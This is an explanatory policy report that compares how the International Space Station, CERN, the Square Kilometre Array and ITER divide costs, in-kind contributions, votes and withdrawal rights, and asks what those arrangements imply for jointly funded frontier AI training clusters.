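# Cost-sharing and redundancy in multinational science megaprojects, and what they offer jointly funded frontier AI compute

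## What are the partners sharing, in a megaproject and in an AI training cluster?

A multinational science megaproject is a research facility so expensive that several governments build it together, split the cost and share its use. Well-known examples include the International Space Station, the particle accelerators at CERN, the Square Kilometre Array radio telescopes and the ITER fusion reactor. Each project has a treaty or set of agreements that sets out who pays, who supplies which part and who makes decisions. A partner is a state or agency that has joined such a project and owes it a contribution.

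Paying for artificial intelligence this way is a newer idea. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes an increasingly prominent proposal for a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory with its own data centres that might confine itself to safety research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes further, outlining a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would itself train the most advanced systems. European states already buy supercomputers together. Whether the older cost-sharing arrangements could work for AI depends first on what the partners would share. An AI training facility is in most respects familiar, a very large building full of costly equipment, but what it produces is less familiar.

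### Four shared facilities

The International Space Station (ISS) is a laboratory of about 450 tonnes that circles the Earth at a height of about 250 miles. Five agencies run it: NASA for the United States, Roscosmos for Russia, and the space agencies of Canada, Japan and Europe (ESA). They launched the first piece on 20 November 1998 and finished assembly in 2010, according to ESA's page *ISS*. ESA's *How much does it cost?* puts development, assembly and ten years of running at €100 billion, which the participants spread over almost 30 years.

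That round number is not very reliable. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG* calls the similar figure of $100 billion an urban legend of unclear origin. In 2014, the NASA Office of Inspector General estimated that the United States alone had spent about $75 billion up to 2013. Of this, $30.7 billion went on 37 space shuttle flights, a figure that depends heavily on how each flight is costed. Congress had capped the shuttle's cost at $380 million a launch, but the government's accounting office found that the true cost was nearer $759 million. At the cap, the same 37 flights would have cost about $14 billion.

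CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Chatham House counted 23 member states in 2024, and Estonia and Slovenia have joined since. CERN's main instrument, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is a ring 27 kilometres around. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build it over a decade. The accelerator alone cost between 4 and 5 billion Swiss francs.

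The Square Kilometre Array (SKA) consists of two radio telescopes. One will have 197 dishes, each 15 metres across, in the Karoo region of South Africa, and the other will have 131,072 antennas, each two metres tall, in Western Australia. Six founding members (Australia, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom) set up an intergovernmental observatory in 2021 to build the telescopes over eight years, according to the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy's *The Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO) is Born*. The observatory's plan that year allowed about €1.3 billion for construction, in 2020 prices, and another €0.7 billion for running costs to 2030.

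ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. Its cost is the hardest of the four to estimate, because the partners deliver most of the machine as finished parts and do not have to publish what they paid for them at home. The usual estimate is more than €20 billion. In 2024 the project's central management asked for about €5 billion more and moved the start of research to 2034.

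### Inside a training cluster

A frontier training cluster is a data centre, or several linked ones, with enough AI chips to train the most capable models. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Technicians mount them in cabinets called racks. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such sites, gives the industry's standard example, an Nvidia rack a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre. The chips must exchange intermediate results throughout the calculation, and a slow network between them leaves expensive hardware idle, so engineers pack the chips this tightly.

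Fans cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to large outdoor chillers, which also make these buildings easy to find in satellite pictures. Electricity limits where companies build, and power has become the usual measure of a site's size. One gigawatt would serve about a million American homes. In late November 2026, the largest known site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts and matches the performance of nearly 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison.

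A few thousand construction workers take about two years to build a site like OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas. A smaller crew then keeps it running, and the researchers and engineers who design the models can work elsewhere.

A training run is the long calculation that produces a model. Engineers start with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, are close to random. They give it text and other data, have it predict what comes next, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. The chips repeat this step an enormous number of times. Later stages reward the model for good answers to set tasks, such as writing working code. According to Belfield, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a frontier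 run lasted months and used a large fraction of a company's computing power.

A training run produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket drive. The same cluster, or any other with enough suitable chips, can then run the model for its users.

The comparison with a collider weakens when a partner leaves. A state that leaves a joint AI cluster might keep a complete working copy of the trained model, the project's most valuable product. Members leaving CERN or ITER cannot practically take their share of the collider or reactor with them.

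### What it costs, and who pays now

In December 2026 Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, made up of $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The cost per gigawatt of total site power is lower, typically $30 billion, because the total includes power for cooling and other overheads. These figures come from a model, and real sites will vary. The investment firm Bernstein's estimate is close to the $38 billion figure, at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion depending on the make of chip, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

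Companies build AI data centers quickly and spend on a scale that no science ministry has approached. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports from a securities filing that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. The property consultancy Knight Frank, in *Artificial intelligence*, expects that capital spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Meta could pass $650 billion in 2026 alone.

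The costs in the table rest on different accounting bases, and the second column gives the basis of each.

| | Cost, date and basis | Time to build | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | €100 billion (undated, ESA): all partners, including ten years of running costs. About $75 billion (to 2013, NASA Office of Inspector General): United States only, including shuttle flights | 12 years in orbit, 1998–2010 | 5 agencies |
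| LHC at CERN | 4–5 billion Swiss francs (at completion, 2008): accelerator only | About 10 years | 23 member states in 2024 (Chatham House) |
| SKA | About €1.3 billion (2021 plan, 2020 prices): construction only | 8 years planned, from 2021 | 6 founding members (Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy) |
| ITER | More than €20 billion (2024): construction, with an estimated value for parts that partners deliver | Site works from 2010, research from 2034 | 7 |
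| One-gigawatt AI data centre | $38 billion (December 2026, Epoch AI): capital cost per gigawatt of computing equipment, without running costs | 1 to 3.6 years to one gigawatt of total site power (Epoch AI) | Usually one company, or an AI developer and the firm that owns the site |
| Anthropic | $895.4 billion (November 2026, Nolan): future commitments over many years, not money already spent | n/a | One company |
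| Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Meta | More than $650 billion (forecast for 2026, Knight Frank): one year's capital spending, not only on AI | n/a | Four separate companies |

Anthropic's total is the figure most likely to mislead, because the commitments run to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. That figure is the one to compare with a government's annual budget, and it is still 17 times the roughly $4.1 billion NASA spends each year on the station and its research. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors computing power on short contracts currently costs it significantly more than power on multi-year ones. Governments that vote money a year at a time could end up paying the higher price.

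A cluster also wears out, or at least falls behind, much sooner than a space station; the ISS partners are still flying modules from 1998. Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site by turning each purchase into an annual charge that repays the capital, with a return, over the asset's life. The charge is 24% a year for servers and network and 13% for buildings. Applied to the $26 billion and $12 billion above, those rates give about $7.8 billion a year, and electricity adds roughly $0.6 billion on the model's assumptions. Epoch's own total is $8.5 billion, which rises to about $13 billion if the chips last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Most of the bill that partners in a cluster would share is therefore for hardware that they must keep replacing.

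Speed may be a bigger problem than money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The SKA treaty took 22 months to go from signature to entry into force, and at the recent pace the record would grow almost ninefold in that time. However, Chatham House points out that chips and servers are modular, so partners could start small and add more. Unlike half a collider ring, half a cluster is still useful because it can train a smaller model.

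### Payment, parts and decisions

The partners in any joint project have to divide payment, parts and decisions, and a partner's share of one is a poor guide to its share of the others. Payment is how much each partner gives and in what form. Parts are the components each partner builds and often continues to own. Decisions cover what to build, whom to admit and who may use the result.

Partners can pay in cash or in kind. A cash contribution goes into a common budget that the project's management spends. CERN's member states contribute this way every year, and the laboratory places the orders. An in-kind contribution is a component or service that a partner pays for at home and delivers instead of money. *International Space Station (ISS)*, a page by the French space agency CNES, describes one example, the European Space Agency's Columbus laboratory, a 75-cubic-metre module that joined the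 station in 2008.

The obvious in-kind contribution to a cluster is a site with a power supply. Electricity on this scale is scarce outside the largest economies. According to Epoch's explainer, one planned 3.3-gigawatt Microsoft site would use about 9% of Britain's average generation, or 5% of France's. Most partners could contribute money for chips but not the chips themselves because, as Belfield notes, many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide.

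Decisions need a voting rule. On CERN's council, each member state has one vote, whatever it pays, and a simple majority settles ordinary business. A formal veto is a rule that lets one partner block a decision, as any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. A de facto veto is the power to stop a project by withholding something it cannot replace, and no charter has to mention it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) gives an example. NASA wants to bring the station down under control in 2031, using Russian propulsion as well as a new American vehicle. Russia had not committed to the plan or even to running the station until 2030, and the auditors said that without that commitment it was unclear whether a controlled descent could be carried out. A government that licenses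 the export of AI chips would hold similar power over a joint cluster, with or without a seat on its council.

Partners must also decide how to share use of the facility. Those in a telescope or a space station mostly divide access time, meaning each gets a share of the operating hours to use or hand out. On the ISS, the Western partners' shares follow their investment. Partners in a cluster could divide its hours the same way, but they would also have to settle who may hold the trained model's weights, who may run the model, and for what purposes.

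These projects can fail in two ways. A delivery failure means that the project is late, stops working or never works. ITER, for example, is late, as its partners first expected to switch on their reactor in 2016. A harmful failure means that the project works well enough to do harm through an accident, theft or misuse, as when a thief copies the weights of a capable model and uses it to break into hospitals' computer systems. Theft is a realistic danger. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels drawn up by RAND, an American research organisation, which is only the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. Redundancy, which is having more than one means of doing a necessary job, can reduce the risk of a delivery failure but increase the risk of a harmful one. A second cluster would keep training going if a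 fire closed the main one, but if it held the same weights, it would also give a thief another place to steal them from.

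## How did the ISS partners divide the bill, the modules and the decisions?

Each space station partner pays for, owns and runs its own modules. The partners never created a common budget or a joint company to own the station. The treaty texts deal mostly with what partners owe each other for things they cannot supply themselves, such as electricity or a launch, and with who decides when they disagree.

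### Three layers of agreement

The top layer is the Intergovernmental Agreement of 29 January 1998, a treaty among fifteen governments. Its full text is a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). Eleven of the governments are European and count as one partner, so there are five partners, one for each of the agencies that run the station. The treaty covers matters that only governments can settle, such as ownership, criminal law and liability for damage.

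Under the Intergovernmental Agreement, NASA has a separate memorandum of understanding with each of the other four partners. These memoranda contain most of the numbers. The other partners have no equivalent memoranda with one another, but NASA cannot use its position to trade away their rights, because changing any clause that affects a third agency requires that agency's written consent.

The third layer consists of implementing arrangements, in which the agencies settle quantities, dates and swaps of hardware. *Second-Tier Agreements in the International Space Station (ISS) Program* (Bartoe, 2005), an account from inside NASA, called this structure essential to the programme's success. The partners could sign first and fill in the details when they mattered. In 2005, seven years after the treaty, NASA still had no detailed arrangement with Europe or Japan on sharing the station's running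 costs. Neither partner owed anything yet, because neither had a laboratory in orbit.

The partners also started before their parliaments had approved the treaty. Under a provisional arrangement that took effect the day the treaty was signed, the agencies agreed to follow its terms, as far as domestic law allowed, until it came into force. The first module flew less than ten months after the signing, although the partners had been at work since an earlier agreement in 1988.

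### What each partner pays for

Each partner pays to design, build and maintain its own modules, including spare parts and control rooms on the ground, and cannot later charge the others for development. It also pays for its own experiments. The partners use a formula to share the common costs of running the station as a whole, which cover joint planning, the main control centres, and launching crew, food, water and fuel.

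Both the treaty and the memoranda require the partners to try to minimize exchanges of money. The partners can settle debts by doing work for the station or by bartering hardware or services.

Each partner's financial obligations depend on the money its legislature votes, and its government only has to make its best efforts to obtain that money. A partner that runs short must tell and consult the others. If a partner fails to do its share, the partners meet to discuss what to do, and the only remedy the memoranda mention is a cut in that partner's rights to use the station.

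### How the percentages fit together

An orbiting laboratory needs power, cooling and a crew. Outside the Russian part of the station, NASA supplies most of these, and Canada supplies the robotic arm that moves equipment. In exchange, the treaty entitles partners that provide such services to a fixed share of the other partners' laboratories.

Under NASA and ESA's 1998 *Memorandum of Understanding*, ESA keeps 51% of the experiment space in Columbus, its own laboratory, and gives 46.7% to NASA and 2.3% to Canada. In return, ESA receives 8.3% of the electricity and astronauts' working time left after the station's upkeep. It may use that share in any module, or sell or barter it.

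Each partner's percentage of power and crew time determines its percentage of the common costs, so ESA, which receives 8.3% of those resources, owes 8.3% of the common costs.

The table lists these shares with the amounts they implied. The dollar and weight figures are estimates from *Space Station Cost to Operate After Assembly Is Uncertain* (1999), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office.

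| | Share of power, crew time and common costs | Common ground costs, fiscal year 2004 | Common supplies to launch each year | Space in US laboratory | Space in Columbus | Space in Japanese laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 76.6% | $233.9 million | 50,556 kg | 97.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Japan | 12.8% | $39.1 million | 8,448 kg | none | none | 51% |
| ESA | 8.3% | $25.3 million | 5,478 kg | none | 51% | none |
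| Canada | 2.3% | $7.0 million | 1,518 kg | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The partners negotiated the link between laboratory space and power rather than calculating it. Japan and Europe each give up 49% of their laboratories, yet Japan receives about 50% more power and crew time. In 1988 Europe and Japan were each allotted 12.8% of these resources, Canada 3% and NASA 71.4%. In 1995 Europe decided to build a smaller laboratory and asked for a smaller share of both the resources and the costs. Canada, short of money, also cut back. NASA took over the shares they gave up.

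GAO estimated that these changes added about $16 million and 3,400 kg of supplies a year to NASA's burden. NASA also gained the right to use more of the station and, as a programme official pointed out, did not have to contribute more hardware for it. A partner can therefore reduce its share without breaking the agreement if someone else takes on the rest.

Crew places follow the same percentages. The memoranda provided for a crew of seven, with three places for Russia and four for everyone else. ESA's 8.3% and Canada's smaller share each come to less than one of those four places, so the agencies even out the shares over successive crews. Europe would fill one place about a third of the time, and Canada about a tenth of the time.

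### What the launch of Columbus cost Europe

ESA had to pay NASA to launch Columbus on the US space shuttle, and it preferred to pay in hardware rather than cash. In an account of its station barters, ESA explains that European industry could build the hardware, whereas cash would have gone to a country outside the agency. The Italian company Alenia built the largest items, and FlightGlobal reported that the work would significantly reduce Italy's shortfall under ESA's rule of fair work return, which holds that each member's firms should win contracts worth roughly what the member pays in.

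NASA and ESA signed the deal on 8 October 1997. NASA would launch Columbus with its first experiments. ESA would supply Node 2 and Node 3, two large modules that connect other parts of the station, along with freezers, spare parts, and engineering and software support.

ESA's account lists goods without prices, and even the launch was hard to price. GAO projected that an average shuttle flight in 2004 would cost $435 million, including a share of the whole shuttle programme's costs. Adding one more flight to a year's schedule would cost only about $84 million, the figure NASA preferred for the station's accounts.

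The agencies soon had to rebalance the deal because NASA wanted the nodes to take over functions it had planned for an American living module. Under an amendment of August 2000, ESA made the changes and NASA became responsible for buying the American parts for Node 3. ESA accepted that the new terms were financially unbalanced, because those parts looked likely to cost much more than NASA had estimated.

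NASA then asked for further changes. ESA had promised nine refrigerator-freezers for the crew, plus a spare. Under a second amendment, in July 2002, it had to deliver only one test unit, and the saving paid for most of the extra work on the nodes. To settle the rest, ESA agreed to modify the cupola, a windowed dome that it owed NASA under another barter. NASA gave ESA a credit towards astronaut training, ten lockers and ten drawers. NASA also dropped a claim left over from the cupola deal, in which it had promised services worth two cupolas and then asked for only one.

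ESA warns that barter makes each side dependent on the other's progress, particularly its schedule. In the 1998 memorandum, for example, the agencies planned to launch Columbus in October 2002, but the shuttle did not carry it up until February 2008. Node 3, the last item Europe owed, was not ready to leave for the United States until 2009, according to ESA's *The European built Node 3 module is ready to leave Turin* (2009).

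A partner can also lose a barter when another partner ends the project it depends on. ESA supplied equipment and expertise for the X-38, an American prototype rescue vehicle, partly to prepare for a later barter involving the finished vehicle, but NASA ended the programme in 2002.

Other swaps worked well. ESA provided the computer system for Zvezda, a Russian module, in exchange for two docking systems for its own cargo ships. Russia had decades of experience with docking, and ESA reckoned developing its own docking system would have cost considerably more than the computers. The computers were cheap for ESA because it was already developing the same system for Columbus.

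### Paying the running costs in services

Europe began covering its share of the common costs once Columbus was in orbit and had passed its checks. Until then, NASA covered nearly all the common costs outside the Russian segment and had most of the use of that part of the station.

Partners could launch cargo for NASA instead of paying their ground costs in cash, at a rate of about $22,000 per kilogram. Europe could therefore launch 1,149 kg a year instead of paying $25.3 million. It also had to launch its 5,478 kg share of the common supplies. If those supplies are valued at the same rate, Europe's total obligation was about $146 million a year. SpaceNews later put it at roughly €150 million.

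ESA first covered its station dues with five cargo ships, the last of which finished its mission in 2015. It had already decided to build no more, so the agencies needed something else to trade. They settled on a service module that supplies propulsion, electricity and part of the life support for Orion, NASA's capsule for sending people beyond the station. To cover its dues for 2017 to 2020, ESA committed €455 million to the module and, as SpaceNews reported, signed a €390 million fixed-price contract with Airbus in November 2014.

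Four years at €150 million a year would be €600 million, so the Orion service module probably did not settle Europe's whole debt. Writing for ESA in *Orion European Service Module Development Status and NASA/ESA cooperation*, Dettmann (2017) says the module only partly offset Europe's obligations. Outsiders can rarely check such sums. When ESA was negotiating its contribution for 2021 to 2024, its head of exploration declined to give SpaceNews a dollar value and called it a "complicated mix of factors".

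The bargaining has continued. In October 2025 ESA invited companies to offer a commercial cargo mission that would meet its obligations, but it cancelled the call in December. European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments* reports that ESA will now pay through its own programme for developing European cargo vehicles.

The weakness of this system for NASA is that payment in services might not reduce the funding it needs, as GAO concluded in 1999. Europe and Japan together could cancel $64 million of ground costs by launching about 2,900 kg of NASA's cargo. But if a shuttle flight that was already planned had room for that cargo, NASA would need just as much funding.

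Canada's payment helped the budget even less, because Canada had already planned to contribute the device it paid with, a robotic hand for the end of the station's arm. In 1998 NASA agreed to count the hand as a payment towards common costs instead, which reduced what Canada owed by about $24 million and 5,300 kg of supplies over up to four years.

NASA officials argued, reasonably, that Canada might otherwise have cut its contribution further, and that NASA might have had to spend substantially more to develop its own robotic hand. Cargo on European and Japanese ships would also free space on the shuttle for research. These benefits gave NASA extra capacity, but not money to pay its staff or contractors. Similarly, if a partner offered an AI cluster a building or a power supply, the others would save money only if they would otherwise have bought it.

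### Who decides

During construction, a control board chaired by NASA decided the station's design, the order of assembly and the connections between modules. The chair had to seek consensus but could decide without it. A partner that objected could appeal to a committee it chaired jointly with NASA. Until the appeal was over, the partner did not have to apply the decision to its own modules, but NASA could apply it to NASA's.

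The Multilateral Coordination Board is the senior body for running the station, and each of the five agencies has a representative on it. NASA chairs it too. Members try to reach consensus, but if they can't in the time available, the chair may decide. A partner that disagrees can ask for consultations and meanwhile refuse to carry out the decision on its own modules. NASA can therefore break a deadlock over the common schedule, but it cannot order work inside Columbus against ESA's wishes.

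The chair's authority also does not extend to political questions, which the partners can settle only by consultation. The board cannot alter the rights in the memoranda either, so NASA could not use a deadlock to raise its own share of the station's power.

NASA has more freedom in an emergency. The partners agree in advance on procedures for the emergencies they can foresee. In any other emergency, NASA decides how to protect the crew and the station if there is no time to consult the partners or they cannot agree quickly enough. NASA also certifies that the station as a whole is safe. To add a module, a partner needs the agreement of the United States and of any other partner whose equipment the module would affect.

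Every partner has a formal veto over a few matters. An organisation from a country outside the partnership may use a laboratory only if all five partners agree. A partner also needs the others' consent before it transfers a module to such an organisation.

The partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful, so ESA could refuse an American experiment in NASA's part of Columbus. A partner that supplies electricity has no such right, so NASA cannot withhold power from a European experiment by arguing that the work is not peaceful. Partners in an AI cluster would have to settle a similar question, because the state that supplies the chips or the power might want a say in what the others train.

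If a dispute persists, it goes to the heads of the agencies and can then go to governments. Arbitration is possible only if the partners concerned agree to it.

### What Russia kept

Russia joined in 1993, and its part of the station has separate rules. GAO describes the underlying principle as "keep what they bring". Under the 1998 memorandum between NASA and the Russian Space Agency (RSA, now Roscosmos), Russia keeps all of its laboratory space and, apart from agreed transfers, all the power and other resources its modules produce. The percentages that apply to the other four partners do not apply to Russia.

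Russia also manages its own segment and certifies its safety, although NASA retains overall responsibility. Russia's control centre in Moscow works alongside NASA's and can take on functions for the whole station by agreement. Russia received half the places in the first three-person crews, more than any partner except NASA.

NASA and the Russian space agency settle their debts through a list of services instead of a percentage. In a 1996 protocol, Russia agreed to deliver half the propellant that the other partners' part of the station would need over ten years of full operation. The services each side provided were meant to balance so that neither had to pay cash, and the remedy for an imbalance was more barter. By 1999, NASA doubted that Russia could afford enough supply flights.

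The agencies sometimes used cash anyway. In October 1998 NASA planned to pay Russia $60 million for research time, money that would help Russia finish its modules. The Jamestown Foundation (1998), an American research institute, wrote that the deal would in effect turn the Russian agency from NASA's partner into its subcontractor.

### Ownership, damage and secrets

Each partner owns the modules it provides and registers them as its own spacecraft. It has jurisdiction over them, and over its own nationals anywhere on the station. A partner can provide a module that it did not build. The 1998 memorandum lists Nodes 2 and 3 as NASA modules, although European companies built them, because Europe handed them over to NASA as payment.

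The module where an invention is made determines which country's patent law applies. An invention made in the American laboratory legally counts as made in the United States, and one made in Europe's Columbus laboratory can count as made in any of the European partner states. Criminal jurisdiction depends mainly on the astronaut's nationality. If an astronaut endangers a foreign colleague or damages another partner's module, the astronaut's own country has the first claim to prosecute. The affected country may prosecute if the astronaut's country agrees, or if the astronaut's country gives no assurance within 90 days that it will take up the case.

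Under the ISS partners' arrangement, a partner that owns a module does not own the results that other people obtain in it.

The partners agreed to a cross-waiver of liability, under which each gives up the right to claim against the others for damage arising from station work, including design, manufacture, launches and operations. If a Japanese cargo ship struck Columbus, Europe would pay for the repairs. The waiver also protects contractors and employees, and each government must make its own contractors and users accept it. It is meant to encourage participation, since a small partner might stay away if one mistake could make it liable for a whole space station.

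The waiver does not cover deliberate misconduct, disputes over intellectual property, or claims by injured people and their families. It also does not limit claims by outsiders. If debris fell on a country outside the project, the partners would remain liable under an older space treaty and would have to discuss how to divide the cost. The harm from an AI cluster's failures could fall mainly on outsiders, in which case a waiver among its partners would not limit the largest claims.

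The partners were more careful with technical information, sharing enough to connect their modules without having to show one another how to build them. Each must hand over the data and goods that both sides consider necessary for the work, but no government has to break its own laws to do so. The partners normally share information about safety and how modules fit together without restrictions. An agency can mark detailed designs and software as export-controlled or commercially confidential, and the recipient may then use them only for the station and not pass them on without permission. Partners exchange classified material only if both sides agree.

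### Leaving

Any government can withdraw on one year's notice. The partners must then try to agree on terms that would let the station continue. If one European country leaves, the rights and duties of the European partner as a whole stay the same.

A partner that leaves must still honour the waiver of liability and protect the technical data it received. The duty to protect data is the closest the station agreements come to a rule for a state that leaves an AI project with a copy of the weights. Such a duty would be hard to enforce, since the other partners could not easily see what a former member did with the weights.

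Canada accepted much stricter withdrawal terms than any other partner. Its robotic equipment is essential to the station, so if Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using that equipment. It must hand over whatever hardware, drawings, software, spare parts and tools the United States requests. If Canada transfers the equipment itself, the United States must pay adequate compensation.

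The other partners had secured the robotic arm by contract, but Russia accepted no comparable duty, even though the treaty describes the American and Russian modules together as the station's foundation. If Russia gave notice, the others would have a year to negotiate over the engines and fuel deliveries that help keep the station in orbit, so Russia kept a de facto veto.

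## How does the Square Kilometre Array share money, contracts and control?

Unlike the space station partners, the members of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA) set up a joint organisation for their telescopes, the SKA Observatory (SKAO), with a common budget and the power to sign contracts and own property. *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (Canada Treaty Series, 2024) contains the full text of its founding treaty, including a financial protocol.

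An SKA member holds a share in the whole project in proportion to the money it has committed, whereas a station partner owns its modules. The member's share normally also determines its access time and the weight of its vote on the budget.

### The funding schedule

A funding schedule lists what each member must contribute to building and running the observatory, and on what terms. The Council, on which every member has a seat, must approve it unanimously. The Director-General, who manages the observatory, then proposes a payment schedule that sets a minimum cash contribution for every member. Members can give the rest in kind.

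Each member pays the same percentage of the running costs as of construction, unless the Council allows an exception. Running costs here include upgrades and the eventual dismantling of the telescopes.

The Council can amend a schedule at any time before it expires, again by unanimous vote. Absent and abstaining members do not count towards unanimity, but under the protocol no amendment can change what a member owes unless that member agrees. The others therefore cannot raise a country's contribution just because it missed the meeting. If the observatory borrows money, no member becomes liable for more without its explicit consent.

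Members therefore know the most they can owe. If the telescopes become more expensive and nobody volunteers more money, the observatory has to build less.

SKA members' commitments are firmer than the station partners' promise of best efforts. Members must pay the amounts set in the schedule, and none can withdraw before January 2031, ten years after the treaty took effect. After that, a member can leave on twelve months' notice if it has met its obligations, but it gets no refund and has no claim on the observatory's assets.

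A former member might keep some of the technology, though, because the Council may grant contributors permanent, irrevocable licences to use the project's inventions for SKA work and for non-commercial research and education. Such a licence is fairly harmless for a radio receiver, but partners in an AI cluster might not want a former member to hold one for model weights.

The Convention does not list members' shares, and two sources give different figures for Britain's. *Tendering to SKAO*, a guide for companies published by STFC, the research council that manages British membership, puts the share at 15% of construction costs from 2021 to 2030 and describes Britain as the largest contributor. SKAO's *United Kingdom* puts it at about 20% of the observatory's budget over the same years, or £327 million. Unless the Council has allowed Britain an exception to the rule on equal percentages, the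 two figures must be percentages of different totals.

### How a contract reaches a member's industry

Under the Convention, a member has achieved fair work return when the total value of the goods, works and services it has supplied "broadly reflects" the contribution it has committed. Individual contracts don't have to meet this test. According to STFC, members can expect their firms to win work worth at least 70% of what they contribute to the capital cost of the first phase, excluding contingency money.

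SKAO achieves this mainly by deciding in advance which country will do what. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that the arrangement grew out of years of design work. Countries expressed interest in supplying the elements they knew best, such as antennas, supercomputers or software. The Council then allocated most of the construction contracts to particular members, according to SKAO's *Procurement & Industry*. Britain's allocation included software, timing equipment, cooled receivers for the South African dishes and the assembly of antennas for Australia.

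For a contract worth more than €200,000, SKAO first alerts its industrial liaison officers, the national representatives who pass opportunities on to firms. It then publishes a market survey, noting if only one country's firms may bid. Firms that respond fill in a qualification questionnaire, and those that pass submit their technical and price offers in separate files. SKAO chooses the offer that is the best value for money, which need not be the cheapest.

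IT-Online counted more than 60 top-level contracts. SKAO pays for most of them in cash from the common budget, and members cover the few others in kind. The common budget also lets SKAO buy in bulk. During the 2021 semiconductor shortage, it was ordering large numbers of programmable circuit boards to pass on to its contractors.

The obvious drawback is weaker competition. In *Doing Business with the SKA Observatory*, Hastings (2021), the observatory's head of procurement, told Swiss companies that there was "Not much international competition", but saw a good opportunity to make firms within each country compete. The added cost is hard to estimate because an allocated contract attracts no foreign bids for comparison. A country with only one or two capable suppliers presumably pays more.

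The rules on origin are also fairly loose. For supply contracts, SKAO treats goods as coming from the country where they last underwent a significant transformation, and Hastings said that procurement staff would not normally challenge a supplier's declaration unless it was obviously false. Under a similar rule, a member of an AI cluster might claim credit for servers that a local firm had assembled from imported chips.

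### Who can outvote whom

Each member has one vote on the Council, however much it pays. A decision is valid only if two-thirds of the members entitled to vote take part.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business, including the payment schedule, loans, the choice of Director-General and the start of a later building phase | Two-thirds of members voting |
| The budget | Two-thirds of members voting, and also two-thirds of votes weighted by project share |
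| Approving or amending a funding schedule | Unanimity, plus the consent of any member whose contribution changes |
| Admitting a member or associate member | Unanimity |
| Agreements with the host countries | Unanimity |
| Policies on procurement, intellectual property, operations and access | Unanimity to adopt, then two-thirds to amend, except for clauses that a policy reserves for unanimity |
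| Giving members access that does not match their shares | Unanimity |
| Moving the headquarters or a telescope to another country | Unanimity, then acceptance of a treaty amendment by every member |
| Expelling a member that has not met its obligations | Unanimity among the other members |
| Ending the Convention | Unanimity |

When all 14 members vote, an ordinary decision needs the support of ten, so any five can block it. Members' financial contributions count only in votes on the budget. Any five members can still block a budget, however small their contributions, but a few large contributors can also block it if they hold more than a third of the shares between them, though even Britain cannot do so alone.

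Every member has a formal veto over decisions that require unanimity, but must attend and vote against a decision to use it, because an abstention does not block the decision.

A member in arrears can lose its veto. If the Council decides that a member has failed to meet its obligations, it calls on the member to remedy the failure by a deadline. A member that does not respond automatically loses its vote and no longer counts towards the quorum or unanimity, so it cannot use its veto to bargain over its debt. The other members may take further action, up to expulsion, but no clause automatically cuts the debtor's telescope time.

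If negotiation fails to settle a dispute, any party to it may take it to the Permanent Court of Arbitration without the other side's consent. Arbitration of disputes over the International Space Station requires both sides to agree.

### What the three hosts hold

The Convention names Australia and South Africa as hosts of the first phase and the United Kingdom as the headquarters country, with offices at Jodrell Bank near Manchester. It could take effect only after all three and any two other signatories had ratified it. Any one of these three countries, but no other country alone, could therefore have blocked the observatory's creation.

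The hosts now have one vote each, like every other member, but the other members would find it very hard to remove them. Moving a telescope elsewhere would require a treaty amendment, which its host would have to accept. Even if the Council voted to close the observatory, the Convention would stay in force until SKAO had met its obligations to the hosts, including the cost of dismantling.

A host that contributes its own infrastructure to the first phase earns credit only towards the construction budget of a later phase, unless the parties agree otherwise, so in this respect hosts wait longer than other members for their reward. The host and SKAO agree on how to value the infrastructure, and the Council must approve the method. South Africa's existing MeerKAT telescope is due to supply 64 of the 197 dishes. If this rule applies to MeerKAT, South Africa will benefit from the credit only if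 the Council approves a second phase.

The Convention does not hold hosts to special withdrawal terms like those Canada accepted on the space station. Separate hosting agreements cover the sites, but the telescopes cannot practically be moved, so each of the two telescope hosts has a de facto veto over the part of the project on its soil.

### How one telescope became two

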